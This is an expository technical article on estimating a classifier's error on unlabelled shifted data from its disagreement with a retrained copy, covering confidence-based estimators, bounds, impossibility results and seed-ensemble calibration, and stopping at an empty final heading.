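# Estimating error under distribution shift from a model's disagreement with its retrained self

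## The problem: a model's error on data without labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". It learns from labelled examples, and its developers normally measure its error rate on other labelled examples that they held back from training. That error rate applies to new data only if the new data come from the same distribution as the old. Often they do not, which researchers call distribution shift. Error then tends to rise, and without labels for the new data, developers cannot directly measure by how much. Many methods try to estimate the error from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. Some train a second model and count how often it disagrees with the first.

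The pathology dataset Camelyon17 illustrates the problem. In the version set up by *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, a classifier predicts whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour tissue. The slides come from five hospitals, and the classifier is tested on slides from hospitals that were not used in training. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) used 302,436 patches from three hospitals for training and 85,054 patches from a different one for testing. The task is the same everywhere, but hospitals collect and process their slides differently, which can be enough to lower accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tumour classifier is right on 97% of patches from its own hospitals but on only 79% and 67% of patches from two new ones.

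Some notation makes the question exact. The original model, *f*, trained on labelled source data (the first hospitals) and is now frozen. For an input *x* it returns a probability $f_j(x)$ for each class *j*, and its prediction $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. The second hospital supplies target data: inputs without labels. Writing *S* and *T* for the source and target distributions, the quantity wanted is the target error,

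$$\mathrm{err}_T(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim T}\left[\hat{y}(x) \neq y\right],$$

the fraction of target inputs that *f* classifies wrongly. The source error $\mathrm{err}_S(f)$ is easy to measure on held-out source data. The difference $\mathrm{err}_T(f) - \mathrm{err}_S(f)$ is the generalisation gap (elsewhere the phrase usually means the gap between training and test error on a single distribution). For the invented tumour classifier the source error is 3%, the target errors are 21% and 33%, and the gaps are 18 and 30 percentage points. A hospital without labels would know only the 3%.

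Labels are slow or expensive to get. According to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, checking radiology software after deployment means comparing its output with labels that radiologists make by hand. In other fields the labels arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions loan defaults, which a lender learns of only months after the decision.

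Detecting that the data have changed is much easier than estimating the model's error, but a change may be harmless. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that do not affect the final layer's output, so the predictions stayed the same. A monitor of those features still raised an alarm in all six trials. An operator deciding whether to switch a model off needs to know its error.

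### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. A hospital with younger patients than the training hospital sees a different mix of images, yet any particular image would get the same diagnosis at both. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the strict definition, which also requires that every target input could have occurred in the source. A new stain that gives slides a colour absent from the training data would break that condition.

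Label shift is a change in the class frequencies, $P(y)$, while the inputs within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, look as they did before. Frequencies can move a long way. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases at Duke were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, iCAD. (The patients' ages differed too, so this was not label shift alone. Real shifts are seldom pure.)

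Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of correct labels for a given input. It would occur if the second hospital's pathologists applied a stricter rule for calling a patch tumour. It can also come from a fault in the data pipeline. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. If a database join fails and fills the activity column with zeros, many of the zeros now belong to active listeners, so the correct prediction for the same recorded input changes.

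Mistaking one kind of shift for another can make an error estimate much less accurate. Leest and colleagues used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. This method relies on covariate shift and reweights the labelled source cases until their inputs resemble the target's. When listeners' behaviour really changed, the estimate was off by 0.01. When the join failed, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for an estimate that assumed no change at all.

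### Learning from unlabelled target data

Unlabelled data can still train a model through pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model produces and that training treats as true. If *f* labels the target data, the fraction of wrong pseudo-labels equals *f*'s target error, but this fraction is unknown because nobody can tell which labels are wrong.

Self-training means training a model on pseudo-labels. A common method is to keep only the high-confidence predictions, train on them, relabel the data with the improved model and repeat. This works when most pseudo-labels are right and the new model does not reproduce the wrong ones, but it fails when the mistakes are systematic, because the new model learns them too.

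Domain adaptation uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data to produce a model that does well on the target. One method is self-training. Another trains the network so that its internal features have the same distribution on source and target, often by using a second network trained to distinguish the two. The goal is normally a better model to deploy. Error estimation leaves *f* unchanged and estimates its error, so an adapted model is useful only for comparison with *f*.

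### Reading error off the model's own confidence

The simplest alternative needs no second model. Let the confidence $c(x)$ be the highest class probability that *f* gives for *x*, and let $\bar{c}_S$ and $\bar{c}_T$ be its averages on held-out source data and on target data. This approach has three standard estimators.

The average confidence method estimates the target error as $1 - \bar{c}_T$. If *f* is 90% confident on average, the estimate is 10%. This would be correct if *f* were calibrated on the target, meaning that predictions made with confidence *p* are right a fraction *p* of the time.

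Difference of confidences estimates the target error by adding the drop in average confidence from source to target to the measured source error: $\mathrm{err}_S(f) + (\bar{c}_S - \bar{c}_T)$. If the model is overconfident by the same amount on source and target, the overconfidence cancels out. The method still assumes that confidence falls by as much as accuracy does.

Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates error by counting low-confidence inputs. It picks a threshold *t* such that the share of held-out source inputs with confidence below *t* equals the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs below the same *t*. Suppose *f* misclassifies 5 of 100 held-out source images, and exactly five images, not necessarily the same ones, have confidence below 0.7. Then *t* can be 0.7, and if 18 of 100 target images fall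 below it, the estimated target error is 18%. Garg and colleagues also tried replacing the highest class probability with negative entropy, which uses all the class probabilities.

These estimates depend on confidence dropping when accuracy drops. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured both on Living-17, a set of 17 broad animal categories in which the test animals belong to subtypes missing from training. For one standard network, a ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 89.2% on familiar subtypes to 56.8% on new ones, while average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. The true target error was therefore 43.2%, but average confidence would have given an estimate of 15.6%. Difference of confidences, which adds the 9.0-point drop in confidence to the 10.8% error on familiar subtypes, would have given 19.8%, still less than half the true error.

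Training pushes the network's probabilities towards certainty on source data and does not train it to be less confident on unfamiliar kinds of input. Average confidence on those inputs therefore exceeds accuracy, and one minus confidence underestimates the error by an amount that depends on the shift. When Su and colleagues degraded familiar Living-17 images with noise, blur and similar corruptions until accuracy fell as much as it had on the new subtypes, confidence fell by 19.0 points on average, compared with 8.9 for the new subtypes.

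Recalibration helps up to a point. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out source data, but a model calibrated on source data is seldom calibrated on the target. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, also found that using one constant for all classes leaves common classes overconfident and rare ones underconfident. Giving each class its own ATC threshold cut the average estimation error from 4.38 to 3.50 points across three image tasks, one of which used skin-lesion images from seven outside institutions.

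Rescaling the scores cannot correct their order. On Living-17, Su and colleagues found that confidence also became worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. This affects ATC because it does not count wrong predictions above its threshold as errors. Concept shift is worse still. If only the correct labels change, *f* receives the same inputs and returns the same probabilities, so its confidence does not change. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) accordingly lists covariate shift as an assumption of both average confidence and ATC. Every estimator needs some assumption about the shift.

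### Judging an estimator

Researchers test an estimator on labeled target sets. They hide the labels, estimate the error on each set, and compare the estimates with the true errors using four measures.

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between estimated and true error, in percentage points.
- R squared says how closely the points lie to a straight line when one plots estimates against true values. It is 1 for a perfect line, whichever line that is.
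- Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) looks only at order: 1 if the estimates sort the cases exactly as the true errors do, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, −1 if they are reversed.
- Coverage is the share of cases in which the true error does not exceed the predicted error. It matters most for methods that promise an upper bound. A method that always predicted 100% error would have perfect coverage and no use, so coverage means little without a measure of how close the predictions come.

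These measures can disagree badly, as two invented estimators for four hospitals show.

| | True error | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| Hospital 2 | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Hospital 3 | 30% | 8% | 33% |
| Hospital 4 | 40% | 10% | 38% |
| Mean absolute error | | 18 points | 4 points |
| R squared | | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Coverage | | 0% | 50% |

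Estimator A ranks the hospitals perfectly and its points lie exactly on a line, but it estimates 10% error where the true error is 40%. It is good enough for deciding which hospital to inspect first, but dangerous for deciding whether the model is safe to use at hospital 4. Estimator B is much better for the second decision, even though it swaps two hospitals in the ranking.

One could fix A by fitting the line and reading corrected values from it, but that requires labelled data from several shifted hospitals, and the line has to hold for the next hospital. Garg and colleagues tried this with difference of confidences on Living-17, fitting the line on shifted images of familiar subtypes and applying it to new subtypes. MAE fell from 24.41 to 13.26 points, but plain ATC still did better, at 10.22, without a fitted line.

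Their main comparison, in mean absolute error after temperature scaling, shows how much depends on the data. The ATC column uses the negative-entropy score.

| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.59 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.46 | 10.14 | 4.21 |
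| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.11 | 25.73 | 11.39 |

ATC has the lowest error in every row, but an average error of 11 points on new subtypes is too large for most decisions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later compared methods over 18 combinations of dataset and shift, with less favorable results for ATC. The error was 8.45 points for ATC with the highest class probability as its score, 12.30 for average confidence, and 12.70 for difference of confidences.

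The tumour data are harder still, at least for the related task of ranking classifiers by accuracy. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested such scores on 45 Camelyon17 classifiers at the unfamiliar hospital. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.192 for average confidence, 0.111 for ATC and 0.046 for difference of confidences, so the rankings were close to useless. On ImageNet-V2, a re-collected version of a standard photograph benchmark, the correlation for ATC was 0.994.

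All three estimators use only the outputs of *f*, the model whose error we want to estimate. An alternative is to train a second model, *g*, partly on the unlabelled target data and compare its predictions with those of *f*. If *g* has learned something about the target that *f* has not, the fraction of target inputs on which the two disagree may serve as an estimate of *f*'s error there.

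## What disagreement reveals about error, and what it assumes

The disagreement rate of *f* and *g* is the fraction of target inputs for which they predict different classes:

$$\mathrm{dis}_T(f,g) = P_{x\sim T}\left[\hat{y}_f(x) \neq \hat{y}_g(x)\right].$$

Computing the disagreement rate between *f* and *g* requires only the two models and the unlabelled inputs. This rate equals the error *f* would have if *g*'s predictions were the correct labels, so its usefulness as an estimate of *f*'s error depends on how well those predictions can replace the labels.

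### A limit on the estimation error

Suppose *f* is wrong on some input. Either *g* is wrong there too, or *g* is right and so disagrees with *f*. Every error of *f* is therefore a disagreement, an error of *g*, or both, which gives $\mathrm{err}_T(f) \le \mathrm{dis}_T(f,g) + \mathrm{err}_T(g)$. And when the two models disagree they cannot both be right, so $\mathrm{dis}_T(f,g) \le \mathrm{err}_T(f) + \mathrm{err}_T(g)$. Together,

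$$\left|\mathrm{err}_T(f) - \mathrm{dis}_T(f,g)\right| \le \mathrm{err}_T(g).$$

This is the triangle inequality, with *f*, *g* and the true labels as the three corners. The distance between any two is the fraction of inputs on which they differ. In *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020) used it to argue for check models, which are second models trained to be right on the target. They built an estimate called proxy risk from the largest disagreement between *f* and any check model in a set.

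If *g* errs on 2% of target inputs, the disagreement rate is within 2 points of *f*'s error. The inequality is almost useless if *g* is no better than *f*. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) points out that two models that each have error *e* can disagree at any rate from 0 to 2*e*. The rate is 0 if they make identical mistakes and 2*e* if they are never wrong on the same input, so two models with 20% error could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of the data.

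### Where the difference comes from

Sorting the inputs by which model is right gives an exact answer rather than a limit. In an invented case with 1,000 target inputs and at least three classes, the original model errs on 300. The second model corrects 180 of these errors, repeats the same wrong answer on 100, and gives a different wrong answer on 20. It also gets 40 inputs wrong that the original model got right.

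| Case | Inputs | Error of *f*? | Disagreement? | Error minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 660 | no | no | 0 |
| *f* right, *g* wrong | 40 | no | yes | −1 |
| *f* wrong, *g* right | 180 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 100 | yes | no | +1 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | yes | yes | 0 |

Only two rows make the error differ from the disagreement, so

$$\mathrm{err}_T(f) - \mathrm{dis}_T(f,g) = P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(f \text{ right}, g \text{ wrong}).$$

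*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses the same +1 and −1 to score source inputs in the proof of its bound. The disagreement estimate is lowered by the share of inputs on which *g* repeats a mistake and raised by the share on which it introduces a new one. It is accurate when both shares are close to zero or happen to be equal.

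In the example, the models disagree on 180 + 20 + 40 = 240 inputs, or 24%, while the true error is 30%. The 6-point difference is the 10% of inputs with repeated mistakes minus the 4% with new ones. Since *g*'s error is 16%, the triangle inequality only bounds *f*'s error between 8% and 40%. If *f* has a source error of 8%, the estimated generalisation gap is 16 points and the true gap is 22.

With only two classes, such as tumour and no tumour, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, write the relation for this case in terms of the two error rates and the joint error rate, $e_{fg}$, which is the fraction of inputs that both models get wrong. In terms of disagreement it becomes

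$$\mathrm{dis}_T(f,g) = \mathrm{err}_T(f) + \mathrm{err}_T(g) - 2e_{fg}.$$

Disagreement then equals *f*'s error exactly when half of *g*'s mistakes fall on inputs that *f* also gets wrong. If more than half do, the estimate is too low. *An Improvement to the Domain Adaptation Bound in a PAC-Bayesian context* (2015) gives a version averaged over pairs of classifiers drawn from the same distribution, in which the average error is half the expected disagreement plus the expected joint error. Measuring the joint error requires labels, although the disagreement can be estimated from unlabelled data.

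### Two conditions on the second model

For both shares to be small, *g* has to agree with *f* where *f* is right and disagree where *f* is wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) state these two conditions in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* and argue that the first is usually easy to meet, at least roughly. Both models learn from the same labelled source data, so where that data was enough for *f* to answer correctly, it is usually enough for *g*. In one test, the source data were plain handwritten digits and the target data were digits on coloured backgrounds. The second models were wrong, on average, on at most 3.39% of the target inputs that *f* had right.

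It is harder for *g* to disagree with *f* where *f* is wrong, because the shared training data that keeps *g* right where *f* is right can also lead it into the same errors. But the condition only requires *g* to differ from *f* there, so a different wrong answer also counts. This helps when the models cannot give the right answer, for instance because a target image shows an object that never appeared in training. They may still give different wrong answers.

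Multiple-choice tests give some idea of how often separately built language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on questions with three wrong options, models that both erred chose the same option much more often than the third of the time expected from random guessing among the wrong options. One pair, from two companies with no publicly stated link between their models, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Models with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

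In a comparison on only 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. None of these language models had been retrained on the test questions, so the figures are weak evidence of how much retraining can achieve. But a second model used for error estimation often has the same architecture as *f* and nearly always the same source labels, so it is more likely to repeat *f*'s mistakes if retraining does nothing to prevent them.

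### The second model's error is unknown too

Both the triangle inequality and the identity contain quantities that require target labels. Checking that *g* is accurate before trusting it would mean measuring its target error, which is the original problem again. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating a domain adaptation model on the target is an unsolved problem, and their method assumes that some such model does well there.

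Adding more models does not by itself remove the difficulty. Platanios and colleagues counted equations and unknowns for *N* two-class classifiers. Each group of two or more classifiers has a measurable agreement rate, which gives $2^N - N - 1$ equations. The unknowns are the error rates of single classifiers and the joint error rates of groups, $2^N - 1$ in all, so there are always *N* more unknowns than equations. For *f* and a second model, there is one equation with three unknowns.

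An assumption can fill the gap. Suppose three two-class classifiers make independent errors and are each better than chance. Writing $a_{ij}$ for the agreement rate of classifiers *i* and *j*, and $e_i$ for the error of classifier *i*, independence gives $2a_{ij} - 1 = (1 - 2e_i)(1 - 2e_j)$, and therefore

$$(1 - 2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12} - 1)(2a_{13} - 1)}{2a_{23} - 1}.$$

If the agreement rates are $a_{12} = 74\%$, $a_{13} = 66\%$ and $a_{23} = 62\%$, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so the first classifier's error is 10%, calculated without any labels. But three copies of one bad model agree on everything, so the formula gives an error of zero.

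Platanios and colleagues accept that independence is rare in practice. Their main method finds the error rates that fit the agreement rates with as little dependence as possible, and its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true rates in two applications. In one, the classifiers used different evidence about the same phrase, such as its spelling or the words around it. There is much less reason to expect near-independence when *g* learned from the same images and labels as *f*.

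### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No way of using the unlabelled data removes the need for an assumption. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple example using numbered, evenly spaced points on a line. The source data are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target data are the even-numbered points, without labels. The even-numbered points could all be 0 or all be 1, and both labellings fit all the available data.

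A classifier trained on the source predicts 0 everywhere. Its target error is 0% under one labelling and 100% under the other. Retraining on its own pseudo-labels for the even points gives a new model, *g*, that also predicts 0 everywhere, so the disagreement rate is zero in both cases. Training *g* another way might change the rate, but the rate would still be the same under both labellings because the training data are the same, so it cannot equal the target error in both cases.

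Ben-David and colleagues studied how to learn a good classifier, and Garg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for estimating error. Someone who knows the labeled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly can determine the target error of an arbitrary classifier if and only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $P_T(y \mid x)$.

If $P_T(y \mid x)$ is known, the error of every classifier is fixed. Conversely, the data can determine the error of every classifier only if they determine $P_T(y \mid x)$. To see this with two classes, suppose two candidates for $P_T(y \mid x)$ fit the observable data equally well. A classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first candidate gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 wherever it gives class 1 a lower one, has a strictly higher error under the first candidate, so the data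 cannot determine its error. Since $P_T(y \mid x)$ also determines the best possible classifier, estimating the error of arbitrary classifiers is in general as hard as finding the best one. This result applies to methods that must work for any classifier *f*. For a particular *f*, two different labellings can imply the same error if their differences cancel.

More unlabelled data would not help, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for prediction sets, where a classifier returns several plausible labels instead of one. If a method has no target labels but is reliable for every class under two compatible labellings, it must return larger sets than necessary under one of them.

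### What covariate shift repairs

The odd and even points satisfy the loose form of covariate shift because no input occurs in both the source and the target, so no input can have different labels in the two. The assumption that labelling stays constant therefore doesn't constrain the labels of the even points.

The strict definition rules this case out, and the problem becomes solvable in principle. Importance weighting then gives the target error as a reweighted source error,

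$$\mathrm{err}_T(f) = E_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x) \neq y]\right],$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the densities of the inputs and the indicator **1** is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Label shift has a similar formula with class frequencies in place of input densities. Garg and colleagues show that the two formulas can give different answers on the same data, and nothing in the data need reveal which one applies.

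An invented example shows how much a classifier's error can differ between covariate shift and label shift. Of 1,000 source patches, 500 contain tumour (400 dark, 100 pale) and 500 are healthy (all pale). The classifier predicts tumour for dark patches and healthy for pale ones, so it misses the 100 pale tumours and has an error of 10%. At a new hospital, only 100 of 1,000 patches are dark. Under covariate shift, a sixth of pale patches still contain tumour, so the classifier misses 150 and its error rises to 15%. Under label shift, four fifths of tumours are still dark, so 100 dark patches imply 125 tumours. The classifier misses 25 of them, and its error falls to 2.5%.

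Even when covariate shift holds strictly, the source and target can overlap too little for reweighting to be reliable. Suppose a kind of image makes up 30% of the target and 0.1% of the source. Each source example of it gets a weight of 300, and 5,000 labelled source images will include about five of them. One mistake among those five moves the estimated error by 6 percentage points. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate, the amount of data needed to learn a good target classifier grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and the number of possible images is enormous.

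The overlap is also hard to locate. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) note that densities are difficult to estimate for high-dimensional data, so they train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs and treat the target inputs it classifies as source as the overlap. Within the overlap, they assume that *f* errs no more often on target data than on source data. Outside it, source labels give no such direct evidence about *f*'s error.

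Ben-David and colleagues found that two conditions together are enough for learning. The first is that the source and target inputs look alike to the class of models in use, and the second is that a single model in that class has low error on both. Covariate shift cannot replace either condition, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that it becomes redundant once both hold. In the odd–even example with even points labelled 1, a simple classifier that switches its answer at one point on the line can barely distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The second condition fails because no such classifier has low error on both sets, which nobody could discover without target labels.

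The retraining method uses *g*'s predictions as the labels, though many other labellings also fit the data, and assumes that they are close enough to the truth on the inputs that matter. Rosenfeld and Garg's worst-case bound instead assumes that a critic can reach at least as large a disagreement discrepancy with *f* as the true labels do. Either assumption may be reasonable for a given shift. Rosenfeld and Garg also warn that relying on an estimator because it worked in past experiments means assuming that whatever made it work will hold for the next shift.

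### Good averages from bad flags

A disagreement also marks a particular input as a suspected mistake, which would help decide which cases a pathologist should review. The estimate of average error can be accurate even when these flags are unreliable, because wrongly flagged inputs offset missed mistakes.

Chen and colleagues measured both, scoring the flags with F1, which combines the share of flagged inputs that are real errors with the share of real errors that get a flag. On handwritten digits, their best method missed the true accuracy by 2.3 points on average and had an F1 of 0.881. On Amazon reviews, it missed by 1.8 points, but its F1 was 0.426. When the number of flags is close to the number of errors, F1 is roughly the share of flags that mark real errors, so *f* had probably classified more than half the flagged reviews correctly.

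The identity shows how this happens. Suppose a second retrained model, *g′*, corrects 100 of *f*'s 300 mistakes in the earlier example, repeats 180 and gives a different wrong answer on the other 20. It also gets 180 inputs wrong that *f* had right. It then disagrees with *f* on 300 inputs, so the estimate of *f*'s error is 30%, which is exactly right. But only 120 of the 300 flags mark real errors, and *g′* has a target error of 38%, worse than *f*. The original *g* gave an estimate 6 points too low, but 200 of its 240 flags were correct.

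ATC, the confidence-threshold method, relies on the same kind of balance. It sets its threshold on source data so that the number of mistakes it counts as correct equals the number of correct predictions it counts as mistakes. Garg and colleagues expect a good estimate on the target if the two numbers still match there.

Such a balance is fragile. Let *r* be the fraction of *f*'s correct answers that the second model changes, and *h* the fraction of *f*'s mistakes on which it disagrees. Then

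$$\mathrm{dis}_T(f,g) = r\,(1 - \mathrm{err}_T(f)) + h\,\mathrm{err}_T(f).$$

For *g*, *r* is 40/700 and *h* is 200/300. For *g′* they are 180/700 and 120/300. If these fractions stayed the same on other target sets, the estimates would be as follows.

| True error of *f* | Estimate from *g* | Estimate from *g′* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8% | 27.1% |
| 30% | 24.0% | 30.0% |
| 60% | 42.3% | 34.3% |

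The estimate from *g′* is exact when the error is 30%, but it barely changes when the error does. It would make a classifier that is wrong 60% of the time look little worse than one that is wrong 10% of the time. Under real shifts, *r* and *h* also change, and a single accurate estimate is not enough to tell whether the second model meets the two conditions or its failures to meet them cancel out.

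## The comparison case: retraining on source data only

The simplest second model, *g*, is *f* retrained with the same architecture and labelled source data but a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. *g* is not trained on the target data, which are used only to count its disagreements with *f*. It is therefore the control for every method that does train on target data. If the disagreement between *f* and *g* already estimates the target error well, training on target data adds little.

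### Co-validation

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) split a labelled training set in half, trained a two-class classifier on each half and measured how often the classifiers disagreed on unlabelled data.

Suppose a classifier trained on a randomly drawn training set gets input *x* wrong with probability $e_x$. Two classifiers trained on independent sets disagree on *x* when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $2e_x(1-e_x)$. Averaging over inputs gives a disagreement rate of $d = 2(e - E[e_x^2])$, where *e* is the average error. The mean of the squares is at least the square of the mean, so $d \le 2e(1-e)$, and therefore

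$$e \ge \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2d}}{2}.$$

A disagreement rate of 18% thus implies an average error of at least 10%. The error could be much higher, because inputs that every classifier gets wrong add to *e* but not to *d*.

Madani and colleagues tested the disagreement estimate with support vector machines on newsgroup posts, news articles and several other datasets. When the training examples were a random sample, the estimate was too low on every dataset, and ordinary cross-validation (holding out part of the labelled data for testing) did better. The result reversed in active learning, where the algorithm requests labels for the examples it is least sure of. This makes the training set harder than the test data, which is a kind of distribution shift. Cross-validation then overestimates the error because it tests on the harder examples, while disagreement, measured on inputs like the test data,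 came closer to the true error.

### Two seeds, one training set

Halving the training set is a drawback when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues found that it is unnecessary for neural networks. They trained pairs of ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and on SVHN (house numbers) until the networks made almost no mistakes on the training data. They varied the width, learning rate, batch size and other settings from pair to pair. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

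The disagreement rate followed the test error closely across these settings, with an R squared and a rank correlation generally above 0.85. For pairs with the same training data, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Small convolutional networks gave similar results, but fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, deviated more. Part of the correlation came from a large difference between networks trained with randomly altered copies of the images and networks trained without them. Among networks alike in this respect, R squared fell to around 0.7.

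To see which kind of randomness matters, Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks of each type on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Sharing the training data makes the estimate about 3 points too low. The identity in the previous section implies that the networks repeat each other's mistakes slightly more often than the second one introduces new ones. This near balance is surprising because nothing in the training is designed to produce it.

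### Why the two rates can be equal

Jiang and colleagues explain the balance by calibration, though of the ensemble rather than of any single network. The ensemble here is the collection of networks that different seeds would produce. For a given input, let $p_k$ be the share of these networks that predict class *k*. Two networks drawn at random both predict *k* with probability $p_k^2$, so their expected disagreement is

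$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

For the error, take all the inputs with the same shares, and let $\pi_k$ be the fraction of them whose correct class is *k*. A network drawn at random is right with probability $\sum_k \pi_k p_k$, so the expected error is

$$1 - \sum_k \pi_k p_k.$$

The ensemble is calibrated if $\pi_k = p_k$, meaning that when 70% of networks vote for a class, that class is correct 70% of the time. The two formulas are then the same.

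With two classes and shares of (0.7, 0.3), the expected disagreement is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42, which is also the expected error of a calibrated ensemble. If the true frequencies are instead (0.5, 0.5), the error rises to 1 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.50, but the disagreement stays at 0.42 because it does not depend on the labels. If the true frequencies are (0.9, 0.1), the error is 0.34, and disagreement overestimates it.

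Averaging over all inputs gives the theorem that if the ensemble is calibrated on some distribution, the expected disagreement between two of its networks equals the expected error of one. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the difference between these two quantities is at most a measure of calibration error, which sums the gaps between the true frequencies and the shares. This bound is loose. For networks that differed only in their starting weights, it was 9.8 points, while the actual difference was 3.0.

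The theorem concerns averages over seeds, but a user has one *f* and perhaps one *g*. A single pair was enough in these experiments because error and disagreement each varied by only about 2 points between runs. Why they varied so little is still unclear. The equality can also hold without calibration, because deviations from calibration on different inputs can cancel.

### The need for labels returns

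The theorem requires the ensemble to be calibrated on the data where one wants to know the error. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the argument circular, because checking the calibration requires labels for those data, and anyone with the labels can measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal also give a shorter proof, which shows that the expected disagreement equals the ensemble's own prediction of its error. Disagreement between seeds is therefore related to the confidence estimates in the first section, and it fails in a similar way when the model is confidently wrong.

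Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration can be assumed by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration got worse as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, even without a shift, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern on two other datasets.

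Jiang and colleagues reviewed a draft of this critique and accepted the point. In the final version of their paper, they write that verifying calibration would need labelled test data and "defeat the purpose" of the method, unless calibration is known in advance. They add that it may be safe to assume calibration when the test data come from the training distribution. This is little help to the hospital with a new scanner, because its test data come from a different distribution.

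Jiang and colleagues' own experiments show how badly the method can fail on shifted data. They used the PACS dataset, which has seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, trained five pairs further on each style, and tested them on all four.

| Source → target | Target error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoons → art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
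| Art → sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Photos → art | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| Photos → cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photos → sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

The first two estimates are very good. But for networks trained on photographs, the disagreement rate is lowest on cartoons, where the error is twice as high as on art, so it doesn't even rank the domains correctly by error. The identity implies that both networks gave the same wrong answer on at least 46% of the cartoons. They had learned the same features from the same photographs despite the new seed.

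Despite their criticism, Kirsch and Gal found that the gap between error and disagreement levelled off as disagreement grew, so error rose almost linearly with disagreement. An estimator can correct for such an offset if it can learn the offset without target labels.

### Agreement-on-the-line

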